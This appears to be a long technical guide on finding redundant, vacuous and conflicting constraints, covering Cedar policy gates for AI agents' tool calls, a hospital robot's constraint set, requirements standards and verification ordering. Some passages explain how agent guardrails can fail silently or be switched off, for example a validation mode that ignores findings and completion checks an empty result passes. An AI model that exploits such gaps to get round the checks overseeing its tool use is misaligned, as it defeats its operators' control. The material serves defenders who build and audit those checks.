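The list covers less than the general redundancy test. AWS defines a shadowed permit as one whose requests another single permit already allows. If one permit covers Gold customers and another covers everyone else, a third permit for all customers can be redundant without being shadowed by either, just as C3 follows only from C1 and C4 together. The list also describes redundancy and impossible conditions only for permits, though forbids can have both faults. An impossible condition matters more in a forbid, because the forbid then blocks nothing.

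The toolkit's comparison of two rule sets can fill the first gap. It reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. A developer can test any rule for redundancy by deleting it and comparing the new set with the original. Suppose the refund rules also forbade refunds above $10,000. Deleting that rule would give an equivalent set, because the other rules already block every request above $10,000.

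Comparing policies can also reveal mistakes made while reorganizing rules. In one of AWS's examples, a photo-sharing app has a single permit that lets people view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits it into two permits and adds a forbid on private photos. The tool reports that the new rules, though they look equivalent, are less permissive, because owners can no longer view their own private photos.

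### What Amazon's AgentCore checks

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and checks each call against Cedar rules. An administrator can describe the rules in plain English, and a language model writes them in Cedar. AgentCore generates a schema from the tools' descriptions and checks that the rules refer to real tools and parameters. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that allow or deny everything and for impossible conditions, and the results guide corrections. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls such rules overly permissive, overly restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

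In an example from AWS, a rule permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items, if it is for fewer than 100, or if the customer is Platinum. The rule allows every discount, even though it lists conditions. The checks would not catch a rule that permits refunds under $5,000 when the administrator had asked for a $500 limit, because that rule allows some refunds but not others.

When someone attaches rules to a gateway, AgentCore checks the whole set for conflicts and redundancy. If it finds an error, the operation fails and returns a description of it. Developers can turn this protection off by setting `ValidationMode` to `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` instead of `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`. AgentCore then creates the rule anyway, according to AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode*. Classmethod's walkthrough *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* uses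 this setting when adding a rule against violent content.

Developers can have good reasons to ignore a finding. For example, a company may want a temporary rule that blocks every refund during a payment outage. But the setting can't be limited to the finding the developer expects, so it also lets through any others.

According to AWS, AgentCore also has a `LOG_ONLY` mode that evaluates a rule on real calls and records the decision without enforcing it. Like simulation, this can show that a rule fires, but it can't show that a rule will never fire.

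### Two rules that each fired 416 times

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Cedar's checks while generating rules for an agent that works with medical records. They started from 88 plain-English rules that other researchers had written with GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro translated them into Cedar, and Cedar's tools checked the syntax and schema and looked for vacuous and conflicting rules. If these checks failed, Gemini tried again, up to three times. Another model judged whether the translation kept the original meaning.

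The researchers don't report how often the checks found a vacuous rule. Their experiment shows that automatic rule generation can include such checks, but not how many faults they catch. The researchers do report how often each finished rule fired when they replayed recorded agent runs. Two rules fired 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before it writes to a record. The other requires the user to confirm the content of every write.

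Equal counts suggest that the two rules may block the same calls, but two rules can also fire equally often on different calls. Even if every recorded call triggered both or neither, a future call could still trigger only one. The formulas settle the question. Both rules cover the same four writing tools and use the same yes-or-no field in a session record:

| Rule | Blocks a write if |
|---|---|
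| Restate the patient | the session record exists and the field is "no" |
| Confirm the content | the session record is missing, or the field is not "yes" |

Whenever the restatement rule blocks a write, the confirmation rule blocks it too, so the restatement rule is redundant. The confirmation rule is not redundant, because only it blocks a write when the session record is missing. If an engineer relied on the equal counts and deleted the confirmation rule, the gate would allow unconfirmed writes whenever the record was missing.

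The same results contain four rules that each fired four times. Three of them concern the patient that a write refers to:

- A write must refer to a patient.
- If the session already has a patient, a write must refer to a patient.
- A write's subject must be a patient and not some other kind of record.

The first of these three rules blocks any write that lacks a patient reference in the expected form. That includes every write the other two block, so those two are redundant, although comments in the rule file describe the three as covering different cases. The remaining rule that fired four times requires a particular coding system for medications. An order for the right patient with the wrong kind of code triggers only that rule, so its count matches theirs by coincidence.

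All of these redundant rules are forbids, which may explain why Cedar's checks did not flag them. A developer could find them by deleting each rule in turn and comparing the rule sets before and after.

### Rules that block everything and rules that never fire

A rule that blocks everything usually attracts attention as soon as an agent tries to work. A forbid that never fires causes no errors, and people may assume that it is protecting them. Which of the two results from an impossible condition depends on the type of rule:

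| Rule | If its condition can never be true |
|---|---|
| Permit: allow the call if the condition holds | it allows nothing |
| Forbid: block the call if the condition holds | it blocks nothing |
| Precondition: block the call until the condition holds | it blocks everything |

AgentCore's codes for generated rules distinguish some of these cases. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets*, a third-party listing, includes `ALLOW_ALL`, `ALLOW_NONE`, `DENY_ALL` and `DENY_NONE`. Judging by its name, `DENY_NONE` would apply to a forbid rule that never fires.

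*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures how often such faults occur in rules that a language model extracts from company documents. Each rule is a forbid or a precondition that links a list of tools to a condition from a fixed vocabulary. For each condition, a table lists the tool arguments it reads and the tools that can make it true. With this table, the checker needs only set operations, not a solver. For example, if a tool takes none of the arguments that a rule's condition reads, the rule can't work for that tool, so the checker removes the tool from the rule.

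The documents came from two customer service tests, one for an airline and one for a shop. The checker found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop:

| Defect | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool needed to satisfy the rule itself | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
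| No available tool can make the condition true | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |

The shop's instructions require the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. The checker repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

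A larger model made some of the same mistakes. Of its 91 candidate rules, six referred to an argument their tool didn't have. Another required authentication for all 14 of the airline's tools, but none of them could authenticate anybody, so the rule would have blocked every call.

Yu and colleagues also merged 42 duplicate candidates for the airline, leaving 10 rules, and 45 for the shop, leaving 5. The model read each document five times to make the results more stable, so a requirement stated once could produce five candidates. The number of duplicates therefore doesn't measure duplication in the documents.

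If a rule reads an argument that the tool lacks, the rule can be too strict or too weak. A precondition stays unsatisfied and blocks the tool permanently, while a forbid may never fire. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation, so that missing information leads to a refusal that someone will notice.

These checks examine each rule separately, except for a search for rules that require contradictory states. Two rules can pass and still cause a deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and it loaded without errors or warnings. Detecting the deadlock would require searching possible sequences of calls, as in the search for unreachable triggers.

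Rules can also combine to block part of a tool's use. In the medical rules that Mondl and colleagues generated, one rule forbids marking a service order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. Another, copied from an existing server's code, forbids any priority except "stat", the medical term for immediate. If the user hasn't asked for urgency, these two rules together block every service order that states a priority. The agent can still place an order without a priority, so a check for complete denials would not detect the problem.

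Some faults in rules show up only when the rules are tested on recorded behaviour. In a telecoms test, the agent's instructions were to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule against sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. Yu and colleagues replayed the rules on recorded runs in which an agent without the gate had completed its task. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, so they flagged it. The same condition would have blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a phone line, and they kept it for that tool.

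The replay is good at finding rules that block too much, but it can't distinguish a useful rule that no call broke from one that can never fire, since neither blocks any calls. Block rates are also ambiguous. In the recorded runs of ordinary medical tasks, the rules from Mondl and colleagues blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write something. The researchers present this as evidence that their rules cover more than earlier hand-written ones, which implemented 23 of the 88 requirements, but a rule that blocked every write would have blocked all 259 runs.

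### Checking rules before and after combining them

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) splits a document into small conditions, each of which applies to one type of user, action and resource, and checks each condition before building rules from it. A condition must allow some requests of that type but not all of them. This check excludes impossible or always-true conditions before a person or a language model reviews them.

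Two reasonable conditions can be impossible to satisfy together. If one sentence limits downloads to released tracks and another limits them to unreleased tracks, each condition passes the first check. The system also checks that each combination of conditions allows at least one request. If a combination allows none, the system finds a minimal set of contradictory conditions, so the reviewer can see which sentences to reconsider.

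In a test with 200 cases, the system's rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference rules in 178. The same language model without the system matched them in 132. This difference reflects the whole process, including the review and repeated corrections, so it doesn't measure how much the checks for trivial conditions contributed. The system finished 197 cases, so 19 rule sets passed all its checks but didn't match the reference.

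These checks can't catch mistakes in the schema, which defines the vocabulary for the rules. In an example about a music app, a band's members may download its unreleased album. If the schema records only that a user is a "band member", the rule admits members of every band. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this, since each check uses the same schema. The reviewer has to notice that the schema doesn't link a track to its band.

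*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes redundancy checks for a more expressive language. Its system, FORGE, uses rules written in Datalog, a database language that can draw conclusions from earlier conclusions. One rule blocks an email if its recipient is external, untrusted material influenced it, and it contains secrets. A rule that blocked every external email containing secrets would subsume this one, because it would omit only the condition about untrusted material.

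Developers can check these rules for contradictions, redundancy and subsumption before using them. Chen and colleagues' system instead asks a language model to merge similar rules. Datalog rules can be recursive. In FORGE, for example, an event counts as influenced by untrusted material if it depends on another influenced event, through a chain of any length. The checks are therefore not always complete and may fail to find that one rule follows from another. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how often their checks find redundant rules.

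### Plans with unreachable steps and completion checks that always pass

An agent can also write a plan before it calls any tools. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each plan as a set of states linked by tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch to take. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks, among other things, that every state apart from the final ones is reachable. If the conditions that lead to a state can't all hold, that branch of the plan can never run.

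In the paper's example, an agent cancels a flight booking only if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. If the plan added a step inside that branch for bookings more than 48 hours old, no booking could reach that step, and the verifier would reject the plan. A separate check makes sure the agent can always leave each state, so it doesn't get stuck halfway.

Unreachable states can hide other problems. The airline requires an agent to check, before cancelling a booking, that no flight has already departed. A plan whose cancellation step is unreachable satisfies this rule vacuously, as does a plan with no cancellation step, but the reachability check rejects only the first.

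On 207 tasks with four language models, agents using SOTERIA never broke the specified rules. They also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as agents using the best alternative method, so they weren't satisfying the rules vacuously by doing nothing.

A similar problem arises when an agent keeps working until a program confirms that the task is complete. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Bounded Loops* that these completion checks can pass because what they should check is missing. One check for a bookkeeping task required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category, but an empty ledger satisfies both conditions. The repaired check also requires all the original transactions to be present.

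They found 47 defects in a catalogue of 69 such tasks, of which they measured 57. The 47 is a count of regression tests, each of which reproduces a defect, so it would be wrong to conclude that 47 of the 57 tasks had a faulty check:

| What the regression tests reproduce | Number |
|---|---|
| A check accepted faulty work | 20 |
| A check still accepted faulty work after a partial repair | 14 |
| A check reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
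| A check rejected correct work | 2 |

The same completion check may account for several of these tests. The paper calls all 47 vacuous, but that hardly fits the two checks that rejected correct work. The count also comes from the researchers' own catalogue, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

### What rules on single calls cannot express

R1 allows any refund under $500, so an agent can make ten refunds of $400 on the same order. R1 also can't require the agent to look up the order before refunding it. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so a rule can't count calls or check their sequence unless something else supplies that information.

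Mondl and colleagues work around this with a program that reads the session history and adds facts to each request, such as whether the user has confirmed a write. The rules can then use those facts. But a solver that analyses the rules treats each fact as an input that could be true or false. If a bug stops the program from ever recording a confirmation, the confirmation rule blocks every write, yet the solver still finds a request that the rules allow. Detecting this requires testing the program and the rules together.

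Rules in other languages can refer directly to the history. According to AWS, AgentCore now also accepts rules in Dogwood, which can require approval before a transfer, limit how many times an agent does something, or keep a running total within a budget. FORGE's rules can refer to earlier approvals and to the events that influenced a call. SOTERIA's specifications can require that the agent check a flight's status before cancelling, and that both calls concern the same booking.

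Comparing such rules requires reasoning about sequences of calls. Suppose one rule allows a transfer only if a manager approved it earlier in the session, and another only if the manager approved it in the same session within the previous ten minutes. The second rule implies the first, but a solver can't detect this if it considers one call at a time and treats the two approval conditions as unrelated facts. The engineer needs either the temporal queries used for the robot's deadlines or a definition that links the two facts.

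A gate that only allows or blocks calls also can't make an agent act, so a requirement to pay every approved refund within five days needs a separate check that the agent paid each one on time.

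## Deciding whether to delete, keep or repair a constraint

The tests have produced findings about nine of the robot's twelve constraints, but someone still has to decide what to do about each one. A solver can prove that C1 implies C2, but the proof doesn't show whether the insurer asked for C2 because it expects the patients to relax C1 one day.

By default, the engineer keeps a redundant constraint but skips its separate verification run. A vacuous constraint normally goes back to whoever wrote it.

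### What to do with each finding

| Finding | Example | Whom to ask | What to show them | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology | C11 | the author | a bad run that the constraint allows | return it for rewriting |
| Impossible trigger | C12 | the translator, then the author | the conditions that clash, with their definitions | return it for rewriting |
| Subsumed | C2, C5 | the author | the stronger constraint and the proof | keep it, skip its check |
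| Jointly implied | C3 | the author | the core of implying constraints | keep it, skip its check |
| Equivalent | C7, C8 | both authors | the proofs in both directions | keep both, check one |
| Unreachable in the world model | C9 | the model's builders, then the author | the assumption or missing value that blocks the trigger | repair the model, keep the constraint |
| Vacuous for this policy | C10 | the author and anyone waiting for the deliveries | runs that show what the robot does instead | keep checking it, and let the author judge the behaviour |

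A single constraint can produce several findings. C12 would also be reported as redundant, since any set of constraints implies a formula that no run can violate. The engineer should then act on the finding that points to a mistake. For this reason, Henkel and colleagues recommend checking for vacuity as well as redundancy. They consider vacuity almost always a defect, so a tool can report it as one immediately, whereas a person has to work out why a redundancy is there.

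The engineer can show ward staff a run in which the robot ignores a meal request all night and ask whether they meant to allow it, since few of them will want to read a proof about C11. They will probably want a constraint like "whenever there is a request, the robot serves it within 30 minutes". The International Council on Systems Engineering's guide to writing requirements (INCOSE, 2023) advises writers to state such times explicitly and avoid words like "eventually". The new C11 excludes runs that the old one allowed, so the engineer has to test it like any new constraint. Until the new version is ready, the verification report should state that the old C11 gives the ward staff no protection, even though every policy passes it.

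When a constraint's trigger is impossible, the engineer should first ask whoever translated the sentence, because the party may have written it correctly. Hauff and colleagues describe a formula whose condition required a speed to exceed FULLSPEED, a constant set to 100, which was also the highest speed allowed. The condition could never be true because the translator had used the wrong comparison sign. If the translation of C12 is faithful, the visitors need to see the definition of "stopped" next to their sentence.

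A redundant constraint can also be a mistake, like the copied rule for the left door that should have been about the right door. Before applying the default, the engineer should ask whoever wrote the constraint whether it was supposed to add anything to the ones that imply it. If it was, it needs rewriting.

For C9, the model's builders have to add the missing wheelchairs, and the disability group should then see a run with one at the lift. If the model is right and the trigger can't occur, the constraint is kept in case that changes. If another party's constraint blocks the trigger, as the infection control team's ban did in the service lift example, both parties have to take part in the discussion.

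For C10, the intensive-care staff need to see what happens to their orders at night. If they are happy to collect the orders at the door, the engineer records that they accepted this behaviour for this policy only, because the next policy may go inside. If the orders wait until morning, C10 needs no repair, but the set needs a constraint that requires the delivery.

The record should also include the reason for each decision. Hauff and colleagues' editor originally let people attach only short labels to requirements, such as "ambiguous" or "unclear". In industrial projects the labels were useful for sorting findings, but many didn't convey the reasoning, so the editor now has a comment field for each label.

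### Reasons to delete and reasons to keep

Requirements standards mostly favour deleting redundant requirements. INCOSE says each requirement should be expressed "once and only once", with no overlap between requirements in a set. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises car software, likewise forbids repeating a requirement in another one in its *Requirements on Safety Extensions*. Deletion makes the set easier to read and leaves an editor fewer places to change.

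The recommended practice from IEEE (1998), an engineering association, is more lenient. IEEE advises writers to avoid redundancy, but adds that it is not itself an error and can sometimes make a document more readable. The danger is that someone may later change a requirement in one place and forget the other. Where redundancy is necessary, IEEE asks for explicit cross-references. IEEE has since withdrawn this document. The international standard on the subject is ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which a committee is now revising.

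USENIX's *Redundancy and Repetition*, part of a software engineer's critique of a published standards document, accepts that some repetition can help readers notice errors. This works only if terms keep the same meaning throughout. In the standards document, repetition made misunderstanding more likely. Repetition in a set of constraints from a dozen parties carries the same risk until the engineer settles on a common vocabulary.

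These arguments fit documents whose writers share a purpose. IEEE has in mind a supplier and a customer who draw up the requirements together. The robot's parties have different purposes, which gives them further reasons to keep their own clauses:

- A law or an insurance contract may require a particular clause, whatever the other clauses imply.
- A party may want to find its own demand in the set without having to follow a proof.
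- Another party may relax the constraint that made the clause redundant.
- If the proof relied on the world model, the model may turn out to be wrong.

C3 is an example of the third reason. It follows from the patients' and nurses' speed limits, but the manufacturer may have set it to protect the motors. Patients considering relaxing C1 have no reason to think about the motors.

Merging C1 and C2 into a single limit of 0.5 m/s, with both the patients and the insurer named as sources, would satisfy INCOSE but lose the insurer's figure of 0.8 m/s. Nobody could then tell from the merged constraint how far the patients may relax the limit. Keeping the figure in a note would amount to keeping C2.

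Maintaining two lists is simpler. The first records every party's clause in that party's own words, and the second, the verification list, contains only the constraints the engineer checks. The verification list can be as short as INCOSE would like. The results still include a line for the insurer, such as "C2 holds because C1 holds".

Deleting a constraint from the policy itself makes sense when the same party wrote both constraints and agrees that one is superfluous, and the proof of redundancy uses only definitions. The refund rules are a likely case, because one company owns them all and R1 already allows every refund that R2 does. But if the company deletes R2 and later lowers R1's limit from $500 to $100, Gold customers will lose the refunds between $100 and $200 that R2 would have allowed.

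### Requirement defects at Bosch

Langenfeld, Post and Podelski (2016), in *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, analysed 588 defect reports from a Bosch project to develop a voltage converter for a hybrid car. The reports covered four and a half years and concerned the system requirements, which numbered around 2,000 by the end. The researchers sorted the defects by which quality in IEEE's list each one violated. The list puts redundancy under "modifiable", along with other problems that make a specification hard to change.

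| Violated quality | Defects | Found after the requirements review | Average time to fix the later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiable | 75 | 3 | 6 hours |
| Consistent | 31 | 9 | 29 hours |

The times include changes to the design, new reviews and new tests. One inconsistency took 86 hours to fix. It involved 16 requirements from different documents about how error signals interact, and engineers found it only in system testing.

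These figures fit IEEE's warning that redundancy does little harm until an edit turns it into an inconsistency, but they are weak evidence for it. The study doesn't count redundant requirements separately or report how many of the inconsistencies arose because someone edited only one of two copies. Three cases are also very few for an average.

Langenfeld and colleagues were surprised to find so few inconsistencies. They think new requirements were less likely to clash with old ones because the product was new and the same requirements engineers stayed throughout. The robot lacks this advantage because the parties wrote its constraints separately and will presumably change them separately.

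The study does give direct evidence that careless copying spreads defects. It found 85 defects in wording, and Langenfeld and colleagues trace most of the harmless ones to engineers copying requirements that already contained the defect.

To keep numbers consistent, the project also stored each parameter's value in a database and used only the parameter's name in the requirements. This caused some errors. In seven cases, engineers had entered a plausible value so that they could run a test, and then forgot to update it when the real one was available. Langenfeld and colleagues still think the method was worth it, because a program can detect many such errors and a number that is stored once can't differ between two requirements.

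For the robot, a shared parameter suits a number that several parties have agreed on, such as the distance at which a person counts as near. Using one for the speed limits in C1 and C2 would be a bad idea, even if both had been 0.5 m/s, because a change by the patients would also change the insurer's limit without the insurer's consent.

### The patients raise their limit to 0.9 m/s

Suppose the patients agree to raise the limit in C1 from 0.5 to 0.9 m/s because their meals have been arriving cold. The engineer has been skipping C2, the insurer's limit of 0.8 m/s, because C1 implied it. The new C1 no longer implies C2, since a robot that passes somebody at 0.85 m/s satisfies C1 but violates C2.

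If the engineer had deleted C2, no remaining constraint would prevent this, and the insurer might learn of it only after an accident. Keeping C2 without recording why its check is unnecessary could be worse, because the report might still list C2 as satisfied.

The engineer therefore needs a *dependency record* for each constraint. For C2, it might look like this before the edit:

```
id:          C2
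owner:       insurer
sentence:    Near a person, the robot drives at no more than 0.8 m/s.
rationale:   liability for collisions
formula:     always (person_near -> speed <= 0.8)
status:      skip while C1 passes
implied by:  C1 (version 1)
relies on:   definitions (version 1); no world model
used for:    nothing
```

Most of these fields are standard. Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan recommend recording a requirement's owner, source, rationale and status, among other attributes, in *System Requirements Definition*. IEEE asks for a unique name and a reference to the source. The fields "implied by" and "used for" add the results of the redundancy tests. They link constraints in both directions, so the record for C1 lists C2 and C3 under "used for". When the patients change C1, the engineer can see there which two verdicts are in doubt.

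The engineer then tests C2 and C3 again, and also C1 itself:

| Constraint | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (patients) | checked, limit 0.5 m/s | follows from C2, limit 0.9 m/s |
| C2 (insurer) | follows from C1 | checked, limit 0.8 m/s |
| C3 (manufacturer) | follows from C1 and C4 | follows from C2 and C4 |

C3 still follows from the speed limits for the two cases, since 0.9 m/s near a person and 1.0 m/s elsewhere are both below 1.2. Its record should now name C2 instead of C1, because the engineer no longer checks C1 separately. Any constraint that a record gives as the reason for skipping another should itself be on the verification list. Otherwise an engineer could skip C7 because of C8 and C8 because of C7.

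The patients have also gained less than they may think, because the robot still can't pass anyone at more than 0.8 m/s, and going faster would require the insurer's agreement. It would be useful to tell them this before they decide.

The policy already in use doesn't need a new verification run. It passed the old C1, so it never exceeds 0.5 m/s near a person, which satisfies both the new C1 and C2. But a policy trained after the change may well use the extra speed, so the engineer has to check it against C2.

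The status "skip while C1 passes" matters even when nobody edits the constraints. If a new policy moves past a person at 0.6 m/s, it fails the original C1, so the implication no longer settles C2. The engineer has to check C2 separately, and the policy may pass it. The same applies if the verifier runs out of time on C1. If the constraints limit the probability of a violation, the record also has to include the percentages, because limits of 1% each on C1 and C4 guarantee only a 2% limit on C3.

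### Which checks to repeat after an edit

An edit that loosens a constraint affects different findings from one that tightens it:

| Edit | Findings that still hold | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen or delete a constraint | the set is consistent; constraints that were not redundant are still not redundant, except perhaps the edited one | every redundancy that cites the edited constraint; whether the edited constraint is now redundant or a tautology |
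| Tighten or add a constraint | the other redundant constraints are still redundant | whether the set is consistent; whether every trigger can still occur; whether the edited constraint is redundant |
| Change a definition | only findings that don't depend on it | all tests on constraints that use the term, directly or through another definition |

The patients' edit loosened C1, so the engineer didn't need to repeat the consistency check. If the building manager tightened C6 from 5 seconds to 3, C5 would still follow from it, but the engineer would have to repeat the check.

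It isn't always obvious whether an edit has loosened or tightened a constraint, particularly if it changes the trigger. An engineer can find out with two solver queries, which test whether each version implies the other. If only the old version implies the new one, the edit loosened the constraint, and if only the new version implies the old one, the edit tightened it. If both implications hold, only the wording has changed, but the engineer should still repeat the tests that depend on the form of the trigger. If neither holds, the engineer should repeat the checks for both loosening and tightening.

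Limits on parts of a total need the same care. Katz and colleagues describe *budgets*, in which several parts of a system share a total such as weight or power, so a change to one part's share forces a change elsewhere. The robot's limits on blocking the lift and the fire door are similar. When they were 2 and 3 minutes per shift, a 6-minute limit on the total was redundant. If the hospital raises the lift's limit to 4 minutes, the two add up to 7, and the limit on the total may matter again.

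Some edits can also change which constraints are worth keeping. IEEE suggests ranking requirements by how necessary they are and how likely they are to change. The Bosch project omitted this ranking because it was going to implement every system requirement anyway, but the ranking can also help decide which redundant constraints to keep. If C6 is only the building manager's preference and C5 is a fire regulation, C6 is more likely to be removed, so C5 should stay even if it is redundant today.

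### Choosing between C7 and C8

C7 (a robot carrying drugs is locked) and C8 (an unlocked robot carries no drugs) exclude the same runs, so no test can show which to keep.

The choice can still matter to the parties. Suppose only C8 remains, and the regulator decides to exempt painkillers that anyone can buy in a shop. The record lists C8 as the regulator's, so the engineer makes the change without consulting the pharmacy, which may have wanted the lock to prevent theft. If only C7 had remained, the pharmacy could have made the exemption without the regulator.

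INCOSE defines a requirement as an "agreed-to obligation". Deleting a party's clause changes what the parties agreed to, even if the robot's permitted behaviour stays the same, so the engineer should ask that party first.

The equivalence also depends on defining "unlocked" as "not locked". Suppose the manufacturer adds a third state, "jammed", for a lock that has closed only halfway. A robot that carries drugs with a jammed lock violates C7 but satisfies C8, because the lock is neither locked nor unlocked. C7 still implies C8, but C8 no longer implies C7. Rerunning the test after the definition changed would reveal this, but only if the engineer had kept C7 to compare with C8.

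The best arrangement is to keep both sentences, check one of them, and list both parties as owners of the pair, so that a proposal to change either sentence goes to both parties. C7 is better to check because the robot carries drugs every day but may never be unlocked. If the pharmacy agrees to give up its sentence anyway, it should remain an owner of C8 so that it still has a say when the regulator wants to change C8.

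## Ordering the verification runs and measuring the time saved

All the parties' clauses stay on record, but the engineer's verification list has only six: C1, C4, C6, C7, C9 and C10. If the policy satisfies all six, it also satisfies C2, C3, C5 and C8, so six verifier runs are enough to check all ten constraints. If it violates one of the six, some of the skipped constraints may need their own runs, and how many depends on the order of the runs.

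### What one verdict settles

C1 limits the speed near a person to 0.5 m/s and implies C2, which limits it to 0.8 m/s. A run of the verifier on either constraint has two possible verdicts:

| Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|
| The policy satisfies C1 | it satisfies C2 |
| The policy violates C1 | C2 is undecided |
| The policy satisfies C2 | C1 is undecided |
| The policy violates C2 | it violates C1 |

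A violation of C1 leaves C2 undecided because the robot may be exceeding only the stricter limit.

C3 follows from C1 and C4 together, so the policy has to satisfy both before the engineer can skip C3. If the policy violates C3, it also violates C1 or C4, but the verdict doesn't show which. A policy that has passed C1 but violates C3 must violate C4.

A counterexample to one constraint can also refute others. For example, if the verifier refutes C1 with a run in which the robot passes somebody at 1.3 m/s, that run also violates C2 and C3. Checking a recorded run against a formula takes almost no time, so the engineer should test each genuine counterexample against every undecided constraint before starting the next verification run.

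### Strongest or weakest first

Starting with the strongest constraints means running the six on the list and then any that are still undecided. Starting with the weakest means running C2, C3 and C5 first. Using verdicts alone, the number of runs needed to settle all ten constraints is:

| Policy | Strongest first | Weakest first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies all ten | 6 | 9 |
| Passes people at 0.6 m/s (violates C1) | 7 | 9 |
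| Passes people at 0.9 m/s (violates C1 and C2) | 8 | 8 |
| Violates all ten | 9 | 7 |

In the second row, C2 needs a run because the policy violates C1. The policy satisfies C2, and C2 and C4 together imply C3, so C3 doesn't need one. Testing counterexamples against the other constraints can reduce the run counts for the three policies that violate at least one constraint.

For a single implication, the better order depends on the probability p that the policy satisfies the stronger constraint and the probability q that it violates the weaker one. Starting with the stronger constraint takes 2 − p runs on average, and starting with the weaker one takes 2 − q, so the engineer should start with the stronger one if p is larger than q. For a nearly finished policy with p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, starting with the stronger constraint takes 1.2 runs on average instead of 1.95. Early in training, with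 p = 0.1 and q = 0.7, it would take 1.9 runs instead of 1.3, so the weaker constraint should come first.

A longer chain of implications allows a third order. Suppose seven parties each set a different speed limit near people. The engineer can check the middle limit first. If the policy satisfies it, the policy also satisfies the three looser limits. If not, it also violates the three stricter ones. Repeating this with the remaining limits settles all seven in three runs. Checking the limits from strictest to loosest takes between one and seven runs.

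When the engineer only needs to know whether the policy satisfies every constraint, the weaker constraints never need a run, because a policy that violates one of them also violates a constraint on the verification list. Six runs are always enough, and the engineer can stop at the first violation, so it makes sense to start with the constraints the policy is most likely to violate. The larger run counts matter when each party wants its own verdict.

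### How D³ chooses what to check

Dureja and Rozier (2019), in *Scalable Verification of Designs with Multiple Properties*, summarise several ways to speed up such work. One is D³, an algorithm they published in 2018 for checking many designs of the same system against many properties, which correspond to constraints here. It works in four steps:

1. Find designs that must behave identically, and keep one of each group.
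2. Compare the properties in pairs, using a model checker on a model that permits every possible run.
3. Store the implications in a table.
4. For each remaining design, check the property with the most entries in the table, record every verdict that follows, and repeat until all the properties have a verdict.

For the first step, suppose the robot's manufacturer describes hospitals with two settings, whether there is a lift and whether it is slow or fast. The lift's speed makes no difference in a hospital without one, so three models cover all four combinations. D³ detects this by fixing some settings and searching for others that can still affect a reachable part of the model.

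In the second step, D³ checks whether satisfying or violating one property implies satisfying or violating another, which gives four possible relationships. Inferring that a policy satisfies one property because it violates another can be wrong. For example, any single run that violates "the robot eventually visits the pharmacy" satisfies "the robot never visits the pharmacy", and vice versa, but a policy that visits the pharmacy in only some of its runs violates both. Dureja and Rozier give an example in which a design that fails one property is recorded as satisfying a second property without a further verification run. That inference is valid if the design has only one possible run, which is rarely true of a robot among people. An engineer who uses such a table for a policy should leave out entries that infer satisfaction from a violation.

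D³ also compares only pairs, so it would find that C1 implies C2 but not that C1 and C4 together imply C3.

### Results on 1,620 air-traffic-control designs

The main experiment used 1,620 possible designs for NASA's NextGen air traffic control system and 191 properties, divided into five phases. Including the time for its own preparation, D³ was 4.0 times as fast as checking every design against every property separately, and 9.4 times as fast in the best phase:

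| Phase | Properties | Median checked per design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 25 | 24 | 1.5 |
| II | 29 | 19 | 2.5 |
| III | 29 | 1 | 9.4 |
| IV | 54 | 43 | 1.7 |
| V | 54 | 44 | 1.9 |

Only part of this gain comes from implied properties. The first step reduced the 1,620 designs to 1,028, which alone would make the work about 1.6 times as fast if all designs took equally long. Phase I supports this estimate, because D³ still checked nearly every property there and was 1.5 times as fast. Dividing the measured speedups by 1.6 leaves a factor of about 6 for implied properties in phase III and about 2.5 overall. Only the speedup from implied properties applies to a single policy in a single world model.

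In the first three phases every property held, so D³ skipped a property only when a stronger one had passed. The factor of 9.4 therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful kind of inference.

Finding the implications took about three hours in total, and D³ became faster than separate checks only after about 120 designs. It did worse on seven designs for a Boeing wheel brake, each with about 200 properties. Finding the implications took about 50 minutes per design, longer than checking the properties one by one, probably because 200 properties form 19,900 pairs and four queries per pair make nearly 80,000 queries. Dureja and Rozier later reported finding the implications among 220 wheel-brake properties in a few minutes, after which D³ ran the model checker for fewer than 10% of the properties.

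*Exploiting Assume-Guarantee Contract Patterns to Optimize the Discovery of Design-space Dependencies* (Hammer, 2023) extends D³ to requirements written as contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee from the system. This shared form makes some implications easy to find. For example, if two contracts have the same guarantee, the one with the broader assumption implies the other. Hammer also uses the form to check the contracts for vacuity.

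### Reusing work from earlier runs

An implication lets the engineer skip a run. When a run is still necessary, the verifier may be able to reuse information from an earlier one.

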